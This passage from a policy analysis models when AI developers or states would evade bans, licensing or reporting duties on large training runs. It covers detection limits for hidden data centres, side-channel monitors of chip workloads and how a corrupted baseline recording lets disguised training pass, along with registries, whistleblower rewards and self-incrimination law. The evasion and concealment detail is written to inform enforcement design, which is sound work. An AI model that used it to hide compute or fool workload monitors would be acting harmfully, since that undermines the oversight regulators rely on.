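In the worked example, with a stealth multiplier of 2, obeying a ban is the better financial choice for a company as long as the covert model is worth less than about $786 million, or 79% of what it would be worth openly. A covert model would probably be worth far less than that to a company that makes its money by selling access to models, because it could sell so little access. Such a company should obey even if the authorities are not especially good at finding covert runs.

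A company that could profit from using a banned model internally needs a stronger reason to comply. It has one if it runs a large lawful business and believes that being caught would destroy that business, because even a few per cent chance of being caught is then too high. It also has a reason to comply if a lawful model is nearly as good as the banned one, although that reason becomes less reliable if legislators keep lowering the cap. Executives who take the threat of prison seriously may comply without any financial reason.

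These reasons are weakest for a small company with no other business, whose founders expect great things from automated research and are willing to risk prison. Such a company could not afford a secret run at 10^26 FLOP if Rahman's estimate of billions of dollars is right. But the Act's pause begins at 10^25 FLOP, where Rahman put the cost of dispersed training at about three times that of centralised training. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for a dispersed run of that size would cost about $21 million.

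## Are violators more likely to be caught under a ban?

For simplicity, the worked example gave a covert run a 30% chance of discovery under both the reporting law and the ban. But the chance of discovery, p, depends partly on the rule. A ban changes how hard the authorities search, what they find suspicious and how much evidence an offender leaves in plain view.

Detection also matters much more under a ban. In the example, the break-even multiplier under the reporting law is 1.02 if the authorities have no chance of discovering a hidden run and 1.01 if they are certain to discover it. Under the ban, it is 6.5 at a 10% chance of discovery, 3.5 at 30% and 0.5 at 50%. A ban may therefore fail unless the authorities can find violators. A reporting law can deter hidden data centres with hardly any searching, although it still needs audits to catch false figures.

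### What gives an offender away

Under a reporting law, large training runs are normal. Suppose a country has 100 sites training models above the threshold, and one has not filed a report. An inspector who visits that site learns little from its size, its chips or its electricity bill, because the other 99 look much the same. The breach becomes clear only when someone checks the site against the list of reports.

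Officials also have less reason to search for violators of a reporting duty than of a ban, since few governments would pay for satellite searches to find an unfiled report. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may not suit rules based on legal liability or on reporting the results of companies' safety frameworks.

A developer that skips a report usually leaves plenty of other evidence. It wants to sell the model, so the product is public. Its staff can mention the project to friends and future employers without confessing to a serious crime. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now, though each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover chips that a developer runs on its own premises. Data centres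 also need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists documents from the suppliers of these components among the possible ways to find hidden sites.

A ban makes an undeclared data centre suspicious in itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit all but small groups of AI chips outside monitored facilities, so an inspector who found such a data centre would not have to prove what its chips had been doing. A ban might also leave fewer projects to investigate. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

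The higher stakes also justify more searching. The new department that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor frontier AI systems at every stage. A judge would probably be more willing to approve a search for evidence of a crime that carries 20 years in prison than for evidence of an unfiled report.

A ban has the drawback of removing the easiest evidence to find, since a company can't openly sell a forbidden model. The company also has good reason to spend more on secrecy. Whether the extra searching under a ban outweighs the extra hiding depends largely on how much hardware the forbidden run needs.

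### How small a site can the authorities find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop known chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations come to require less compute.

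They reason that inspectors can cut the power to a known site as a last resort. Governments can also follow new chips from the factory, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Neither approach works on an unknown site. Scher likewise considers secret data centres the hardest problem in enforcing limits on AI research.

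Public information already reveals where some frontier AI chips are and who owns most of them. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible facilities, so a wider search would find more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed the rest to China (1.12 million) and to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners (3.36 million).

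Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is far more than a frontier training run needs, but it is only a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. Chips with no known owner may be in ordinary companies or universities, and nothing suggests that anyone has secretly gathered a million of them.

If nobody is actively concealing a site, Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest that can practically be detected at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size stands out in satellite images because its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. Smaller data centres look more like other commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide,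 compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number above 10 megawatts at about 500, which inspectors could plausibly visit one by one.

The evidence for this limit is thin. In the single open analysis behind it, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a general rule. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than outside researchers.

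Concealment could instead raise the limit. If an operator actively hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also acknowledge that the effect of concealment is very uncertain. A company that breaks a ban would certainly try to hide its site, so the limit of 10,000 is probably too optimistic for the cases that matter most.

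The limit also helps show which caps a government could enforce. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP and nearly ten months to perform 10^26. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a cap at 10^26 FLOP than for enforcing the pause at 10^25 FLOP in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

A longer run also gives the authorities more time to discover it. Suppose they have a 3% chance of discovering a covert run in any month. A four-month run then has an 11% chance of being discovered before it finishes. If secrecy makes the run three times as long, the chance rises to 31%. The developer could finish sooner by using more chips, but the extra purchases, staff and sites would leave more evidence.

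### The small number of companies with enough chips

The authorities might be able to watch every company capable of training a frontier model, even if they couldn't find every building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued this in 2025 in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre compute to train such a model, even if they split the work among several sites. A government could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who rented large amounts of compute from several providers at once.

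More recent figures support the claim that ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But others still owned the remaining 29%. Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of ownership, and it attributes a significant minority of compute to "Other" customers outside the main groups it tracks.

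Heim and Pilz's argument holds only while dangerous models need enormous training runs. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 2,000 after one year. Regulators would soon have to watch many more than a dozen companies.

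Heim and Pilz expected frontier models to need more compute over time, which may well be true. But a ban usually forbids everything above a fixed limit, so a company could break a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP without being one of the few able to train frontier models. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning may also make large facilities less necessary, because it suffers less from slow links between sites.

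Concentrated chip ownership is most useful for identifying suspects. The companies with the most chips are among those most able to break a ban, but they will also have thousands of chips running for lawful reasons. An inspector who knows that Tarn owns 50,000 chips still can't tell from that whether 10,000 of them are training a forbidden model.

### When running existing models is still legal

Most proposed bans would let companies keep running their existing models (inference). This weakens the motive to cheat, but it also means that busy data centres remain normal, as they do under a reporting law, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing.

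Barnett argues that training dangerous models is much easier to restrain than running them. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. To enforce a ban on running such models, inspectors would have to watch a vast number of small sites, so they have a better chance of stopping the training.

Researchers have begun to test whether outsiders can tell when chips are being used for training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that checks nine readings once a second, including temperature, power use and memory use, all of which Nvidia chips already provide. The method doesn't require access to the developer's code, model or data, and it doesn't slow the chips down. Companies would find it easier to accept because inspectors could check for training without learning trade secrets.

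An inspector may not trust readings from a chip the suspect controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore attached an external probe to one Nvidia H200 and measured the electric current the chip drew. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

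Disguised training is harder to detect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's main method detected only 48% to 88% of one kind of disguised training, although a second test raised this to at least 98%. Kimpson recorded the chip's current during the work its operator had declared and looked for anything that departed from the recording, rather than teaching a program to recognise training.

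Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training in a test on 23.4 hours of data from one H200. During a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is an excellent rate for a single chip but could be unmanageable in a data centre, where 10,000 chips would produce more than 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could focus on times when many chips raised the alarm together, since a large run uses thousands at once, but nobody has tested the method on that scale. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

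The method also depends on an accurate recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so inspectors realise something is wrong. But if someone has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording process and keep testing the monitor.

If governments don't trust any of these methods, they can order companies to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would sacrifice the income from existing models. A shutdown would also make evasion more tempting, because companies that complied would have less lawful business to fall back on.

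### Registries, rewards and inspections

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman rates several measures by how well they would work against private evaders and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The table adds the part of the developer's calculation that each measure would change.

| Measure | What it raises | Effectiveness against private evaders | Burden on others |
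|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Chance of discovery | High | Low |
| Whistleblower programme | Chance of discovery | High | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Chance of discovery | Medium | Low |
| Registration threshold on memory as well as speed | Stealth multiplier and chance of discovery | Medium | Low |

A chip registry records who has each AI chip, along with every transfer and disposal. It is especially useful against dispersed training, which wastes some of its computing power and so needs more chips. Future chips could also exchange timed signals with known servers, which would show roughly where the chips are. If many stopped responding, the authorities would know something was wrong. But manufacturers can't add this feature to many of the chips already in use, so officials would have to track those through sales records and inspections.

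A registry needs a rule for which groups of chips owners must register. Existing proposals set a limit on computing speed, but a site's memory also restricts which models it can train. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the proposed international agreement and wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has therefore added a limit on memory. An evader would then have to train a smaller model or divide a large one among more sites.

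MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimated in April that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's paper, published a month later, estimated an increase of about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Even the smaller increase could be enough to deter evasion, because it would raise a stealth multiplier of 3 to 4.5, and in the worked example evading the ban stops being worthwhile at 3.5.

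Both sources estimate that an evader would also need about five times as many sites. If staff numbers grew in proportion, the 50 people in the earlier example would become 250. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would rise from just under 40% to 92%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figure could be quite different, but more people would still have to keep the secret.

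Rewards could make each of those people more likely to report. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a reward doubled each person's chance of reporting to 2%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the original 50 would report.

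These rewards would be much larger under a ban than under most reporting laws. An informant would receive between $50 million and $150 million from the $500 million fine in the worked example. Under SB 53, where the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, the reward would be at most $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. But a ban that relied on prison and dissolution might collect little money, in which case the government would have to fund the rewards another way.

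Short-notice inspections let the authorities follow up a tip before the evidence disappears. According to Scher, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any facility in any member country, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever used this power. The treaty is therefore a useful legal model, but it doesn't show how well such inspections work. Rahman expects them to be particularly useful against dispersed training, because evidence at one site can lead inspectors to the others.

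### Why a ban needs reporting duties

All these measures work better if the authorities already know where the lawful chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations that countries make when they join an agreement. Inspectors can then concentrate on the chips that are unaccounted for.

Suppose inspectors have found 1,000 large data centres and one of them belongs to an evader. If owners don't have to declare their sites, inspectors may have to investigate all 1,000. If the owners of the other 999 have declared them and accepted monitoring, only the undeclared site is left to investigate. Without a duty to declare, even an excellent satellite search would leave inspectors with a long list of buildings and no quick way to tell which were illegal.

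Purchase records serve the same purpose. If suppliers report selling Tarn 50,000 chips and Tarn declares only 40,000, officials can ask about the other 10,000 without knowing where they are. To hide them, Tarn would have to falsify its declaration and hope that no supplier, cloud company or former employee contradicted it.

Reports about models are less useful for catching violators than reports about hardware. Under SB 53, California can learn that a company has released a powerful model, but it doesn't get a list of the company's chips. US Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, but that duty ended with the order.

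Barnett recommends that governments start collecting reports on hardware stockpiles now. The reports would cost fairly little and would preserve the option of a ban later. If officials tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the ban began. Until they start tracking, each year's sales add to the number of chips they would have to find.

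## When does a duty to report or seek approval start to work like a ban?

A developer that fears a ban could have a reason not to report its hardware if the reports would make a later ban easier to enforce. Under an ordinary reporting law, a developer that files its report keeps its model. But if officials might use the report to stop the training run, or if the developer needs permission that it may not get, it could lose its model by being honest.

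### Applying for a licence

A developer that applies for a licence has a chance q of approval. If the authority approves the run, the developer trains the model openly and gains V − K. If the authority refuses, the developer is left with its lawful fallback, V0. In either case, waiting for the decision costs it d. On average, applying is worth

q(V − K) + (1 − q)V0 − d

With the figures from the worked example, this comes to 200 + 700q − d, in millions of dollars. Evading a licensing law at a stealth multiplier of 3 is worth 250, the same as evading a ban, if the penalty and the chance of discovery are also the same. Applying is therefore better if

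q > (50 + d)/700

The developer should apply if its chance of approval is above about 14% when waiting costs $50 million, or above 50% when waiting costs $300 million.

Developers usually know more about their own plans than the authority does. A developer planning an ordinary commercial model can expect approval and has little reason to hide it, but one that wants a model to automate AI research may expect a refusal. The incentive to evade is therefore strongest for the runs the authority would most want to stop. Licensing still has an advantage over a total ban, because most developers would apply and the authority could concentrate on finding the few that didn't.

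A developer could also apply, be refused and then train the model in secret, but it would already have told the authority exactly what it wanted to build. In the worked example, evasion stops being profitable once the chance of discovery rises from 30% to 33%, so a little extra scrutiny from the authority would deter a refused applicant. A developer determined to have the model may therefore prefer not to apply.

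Some proposals, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, require one approval before development and another before release. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of approval at each stage and will have spent $100 million on training by the second. Applying is then worth $350 million before the cost of delay, and the developer would evade if delay cost more than $100 million. With a single approval at 50%, it would accept a delay costing $300 million. The authority could reduce the incentive to evade by telling developers at the first stage what a model must do to pass the second.

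### Why delay matters more in a race

Waiting costs more when a model loses its value quickly. Suppose the model in the example would earn its $1 billion evenly until a better model replaced it on a fixed date. Each day of waiting then costs the developer a day's income. The table shows how likely approval must be for applying to be better than evading.

| Time until a better model replaces it | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
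|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Six months | 18% | 31% | 78% |

A developer can tolerate a 90-day wait for approval if its model will sell for two years. If models become outdated in six months, the same wait uses up half of the model's commercial life, and only a developer that is fairly confident of approval would apply.

The three waiting times come from a 2026 debate about US government review of new models before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft order in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the White House withdrew the draft after President Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies in competing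 with Chinese models.

A delay does less harm to a company if its competitors have to wait too. If every developer waits 30 days, customers get each new model a month later, but no developer falls behind the others. A developer loses much more if its competitors avoid the wait because they are abroad or are evading the law. When one company evades successfully, waiting therefore does more harm to the others, which gives them more reason to evade as well.

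Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that slowing down might do the United States little harm, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. But a particular company could still lose many of its customers because of such a delay.

The table also assumes that secrecy takes no extra time, which is unlikely for a run on dispersed chips. If secrecy delayed the model by as much as the licence did, the developer would need only a 7% chance of approval.

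### How a voluntary review came to resemble licensing

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary system. Developers can ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough for the order to cover it. If they are, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

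Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group instead of to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance and had limited the release at their request, but that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. By 8 July, OpenAI reportedly had the government's permission for a broad launch.

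The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress. The Center, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, reasons that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the government's request as optional. It accepts, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

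The twelve-day delay was mild. If GPT-5.6 had been the model in the example, with two years of sales ahead of it, the delay would have cost about $16 million, and OpenAI would have needed less than a 10% chance of approval for applying to be worthwhile. The review also covered the release of finished models, so a company could not have avoided it by hiding a data centre.

Uncertainty may deter applicants more than a twelve-day wait. The government finalised its review framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers. A developer that can't see the criteria has no good way to estimate q, and a cautious one may assume the worst.

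### When a report could stop the run

A pure reporting law doesn't let officials refuse a run, but they might use the report to stop the run under another law, or to persuade legislators to pass one. In the worked example, a developer that files its report is about $198 million better off than one that hides its run at a multiplier of 3.

Now suppose that reporting brings a chance r that the authorities will stop the run before training begins. The developer would then be left with its fallback of $200 million instead of the $900 million it could have made by training openly, a loss of $700 million. Hiding pays if

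r > 198/700, or about 28%

At a multiplier of 2, the developer does better by hiding once r exceeds 14%. The risk also matters more if the authorities stop the run late. If they did so only after the developer had spent $100 million on training, the loss would be $800 million, and the 28% figure would fall to 25%.

Each percentage point of r adds $7 million to the expected cost of reporting, compared with $2 million for the paperwork, and it adds more if the model is more valuable. If r is 10%, the break-even multiplier under the reporting law rises from 1.02 to 1.72, slightly more than the 1.6 implied by the 330-machine experiment.

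The term r should include only the extra risk that reporting creates. If legislators would pass the same ban without the report, and the authorities would find the run anyway, the developer loses nothing more by filing. But a report that describes a dangerous new ability could persuade legislators to act. Developers with the most alarming results, whose reports the government most needs, therefore have the most reason to keep quiet.

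The 28% figure assumes that a hidden run escapes the later ban. If hiding the run became a breach of the ban, with the same 30% chance of discovery and $500 million fine as in the original example, hiding would be worthwhile only if r were above about 79%. The developer might also be unable to sell its secret model once the ban was in force. If the model were then worth only $200 million to its own research, hiding would never be worthwhile, however likely the ban. So a developer has good reason to hide a run for fear of a later ban only if it expects the secret to last and can make a great deal of money from the model without customers.

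Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect, in which people who reveal what they can do get stricter terms later. In the Soviet Union, a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the following year, so its managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Likewise, if a regulated electricity company cuts its costs, the regulator may lower its permitted prices at the next review.

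An AI developer could respond to the ratchet more cheaply than by hiding a data centre, either by describing its results vaguely or by not running a test whose result it would have to report. A false report has a stealth multiplier close to 1, so when fines are low, even a small chance of a later ban can make lying more attractive than reporting honestly.

Companies and their lawyers already seem to consider how officials might later use information when weighing whether to disclose it. Clark, in *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight*, reports that some AI leaders worried that voluntary reviews would turn into stricter controls on releases. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* advises developers to insist on legal and technical protection for their information before they give the government access to a model. After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms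 and AI* (2026) told companies to expect more investigations by Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Lawyers tend to advise caution, and none of this suggests that any company has hidden a run.

### When registering amounts to confessing

The conflict is sharpest when one law requires people to report what another law forbids. In the 1960s, US federal law required anyone who accepted bets to register with the tax authorities every year and pay a $50 tax. Nearly every state prohibited gambling, and the tax authorities gave prosecutors lists of the people who had paid. A gambler who complied therefore supplied evidence that he was breaking state law.

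In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Connecticut man who had failed to register as a gambler and pay the federal tax on taking bets. The Court found that every part of the registration process would have incriminated him, and the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. It rejected its earlier reasoning that a gambler could avoid confessing by giving up gambling, because this protection covers the guilty as well as the innocent. The Court also applied the protection to bets a gambler had not yet taken, since registering could later help prove that he had taken them.

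On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about guns in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). Federal law required some owners to register weapons such as machine guns and sawn-off shotguns, which Congress had chosen because it thought mainly criminals used them. The Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defence for an owner who had failed to register such a weapon.

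Tarn could not use this defence because the US privilege against self-incrimination does not protect corporations. Managers generally can't use it to withhold company records either, even records that incriminate them personally.

But a company faces the same incentives as a gambler. Suppose a law bans runs above 10^25 FLOP and also requires developers to report them. A developer that reports a forbidden run is certain to lose the model and pay the $500 million fine. If it stays silent, it has a 70% chance of keeping the model. An additional $1 million fine for failing to report would hardly affect its decision, so the reporting duty would persuade few offenders to come forward. The duty could still help prosecutors, because it is easier to prove that a company filed no report than to prove what its chips were doing.

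In *Marchetti*, the Court contrasted the gambler with a fruit wholesaler in an earlier case. The government could demand the wholesaler's records because he was in a lawful, regulated trade and had to keep only the kind of records he already kept. The gambling law was aimed at people the authorities already suspected of crimes. A ban on large training runs could use the same distinction by requiring reports about things that remain legal, such as owning AI chips, which companies can declare without admitting to a crime.

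### Combining disclosure with a cap

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose combining reporting with a limit on AI research. Companies would log all their computing work and publish how they divide it between serving customers, research and other uses. An independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then have to limit the share of computing they use for "capabilities" research, meaning work that makes models more powerful.

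In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under the limit, research gets 19% and customers get 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

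A company that only has to publish its figures gains little from understating its research, apart from better publicity. Under a cap, every hour of research it disguises as other work lets it do more research than its competitors. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that their basic checks are not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under this pressure.

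If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could really be spending 21% on capabilities research. That is two-fifths more than the law would allow but only a third of the 64% in the example, so the audits would be accurate enough for the cap to slow research considerably. They would be much less useful for enforcing a low cap on individual runs. If Tarn owned 50,000 H100s, 6% of them would be 3,000, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months.

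Larsen and Dean want companies to start publishing audited figures before any cap becomes law, partly because this would make later regulation "faster to write and more workable". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also presents disclosure as the first step towards slowing AI development. A company that opposes a cap could conclude from this that its disclosures will help bring one about.

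Other companies might want the disclosures for the same reason. A company that would slow down if its competitors did can't currently check their promises, and Larsen and Dean argue that audited figures would let companies trust one another. According to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. Signing a letter is easy, and employees don't decide their companies' policies. Still, a company that wants a limit on all companies has less reason to fear that disclosure will lead to one.

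The design of the limit also affects how honestly companies report danger. Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a fixed cap on research compute, from conditional ones, which apply only if a model passes some threshold of capability or risk. A conditional limit avoids restricting safe models, but it gives a company a reason to report that its model is safe, because an alarming test result triggers the restriction. A company under a fixed cap has less reason to hide alarming results, because it faces the same limit whatever its tests show.

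A fixed limit still gives companies a reason to misreport how they use their chips. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap about as good as, or slightly better than, the earlier idea of letting companies use only older models for AI research. Lifland argues that inspectors would also need a full account of a company's compute to enforce the older-models rule, since the company could otherwise run its newest model on unmonitored chips.

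### Making it safer to report

Governments can reduce the penalty for developers that report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer that broke a reporting law by hiding a training run has a 30% chance of paying a $600 million fine, or $180 million on average. If the law lets it confess and pay a fixed $180 million, or slightly less, it has a reason to come forward. A developer still deciding whether to hide a run can expect to pay about the same as before, and the authorities save the cost of an investigation when a developer confesses.

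The discount is much less effective under a ban, because a developer that confesses also loses its model. Suppose the developer in the original ban example has finished its secret model, and confessing would mean giving it up and returning to lawful business worth $200 million. If the developer also has to pay the full $500 million fine, confessing makes sense only if it thinks its chance of discovery has risen above 87%. If the government waives the whole fine, the threshold falls to 53%. Leniency would therefore work mainly on developers that believe investigators are close. Rewards for whistleblowers would help, because they give each conspirator a reason to fear that another will talk first.

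A very generous discount would also make evasion less risky, because a developer could start a covert run and plan to confess if an investigation came near it. The authorities could discourage this by offering leniency only to developers that come forward before an investigation begins.

An amnesty, a temporary offer to forgive past breaches, is most useful when a new rule begins. In 1968, the year of the *Haynes* decision, Congress gave gun owners 30 days to register their weapons without punishment. A government that introduced licensing for AI could similarly let developers declare existing models and unregistered chips. But developers that expect another amnesty have a reason to wait for it. A 50% chance that one will arrive before the authorities discover the run would cut an average penalty of $180 million to $90 million.

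Limits on how officials may use reports address the fear of self-incrimination more directly. After *Haynes*, Congress rewrote the gun law. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new version, noting that it covered everyone who possessed such weapons except the federal government. PastPaperHero's *United States v. Freed*, a summary of the case, explains that the new law required the person transferring a gun to register it and limited how the information could be used.

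A limit on the use of reported information has to be broad to give full protection. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), an earlier case about the registration of Communist Party members, the U.S. Supreme Court found a promise of immunity inadequate because investigators could still use the registration form as a lead. But broad protection makes enforcement harder. When the government proposed restricting the use of gambling registrations in *Marchetti*, the Court replied that state prosecutors would then have to show in every case that their evidence came from somewhere else. It left Congress to decide whether to impose the restrictions.

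Protection from prosecution would remove only part of an AI developer's risk. In the example of the later ban, the developer would lose $700 million from stopping the run even if nobody fined it. A government could promise to let every reported run finish, but then it could not intervene if a report revealed a serious danger. It could instead keep the power to stop a run and compensate the developer. If compensation covered $500 million of the loss, hiding the run would be rational only if r were above 99%. But taxpayers would then be paying companies to abandon dangerous projects, and some companies might propose such projects to collect the money.

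Any such promise also has to be believable. The June 2026 order disclaimed compulsory licensing, and ten days later another part of the government used export controls to restrict two models. The promise covered only one part of the order, so this didn't break it, but a developer would have been unwise to rely on it. Congress could make a stronger promise with a law binding every agency, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

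Deadlines for decisions would limit how much a developer loses by applying for a licence. In the market where models last six months, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of approval a developer needs from 78% to 31%. The real delay can be longer than the official one. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that under the US order, a broad release usually follows a period when only trusted partners have the model, so the public may wait more than 30 days.

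Legislators also have to decide what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed office could let a dangerous run through. If it counts as refusal, the deadline barely helps the applicant. Officials rushing to meet a deadline might refuse applications they don't have time to understand. In the six-month market, a 90-day review with an 80% chance of approval is worth $267 million to the developer, while a 30-day review with a 30% chance is worth $246 million, slightly less than evading.

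Starting the review earlier would help more than rushing the decision. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so the authority could review a plan while the developer prepares its data and chips. A 90-day review that began 90 days before the planned start would not delay the run.

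## Does the answer change when the evader is a government?

Amnesties, deadlines and compensation all depend on a government that can enforce its rules on the developer. No similar authority exists over governments, so if a state trains a forbidden model, only other states can stop it. A state also lacks several of the reasons a company has for obeying a ban. Even reporting is riskier for a state, because what it discloses could help a rival attack it.

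### The calculation for a state

A high stealth multiplier is less of an obstacle to a state than to a company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. At a multiplier of 3, training the most expensive of those models covertly would cost $9 billion. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. A state responsible for a tenth of that would spend about 3% of one year's military budget on the covert run.

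Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart make a similar argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They write that if splitting a training run among 20 data centres made it 30% more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford the extra cost. The 30% is an illustration, but the argument would hold for a much larger figure. Chips may be a tighter limit than money, since a state can't easily buy more of them if suppliers refuse to sell to it.

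Secrecy also destroys less of a model's value for a state than for a company. A company that keeps its model secret loses most of its customers, but a state might want the model for intelligence work, cyberattacks or weapons research, which it would keep secret anyway. The main exception is deterrence, because a rival has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it. Even then, the state can hide the model during training and reveal it afterwards.

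The penalty changes most. A state pays no fines, and it doesn't automatically lose its model when the evasion is discovered, because no court can order the police to seize it. In the worked example of a ban, the break-even multiplier was 3.5. If we treat the money in that example as a stand-in for whatever a government values, the multiplier rises to 6.5 for a state that would keep its model after discovery, and to 8 if other states also failed to retaliate.

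### A draft agreement between states

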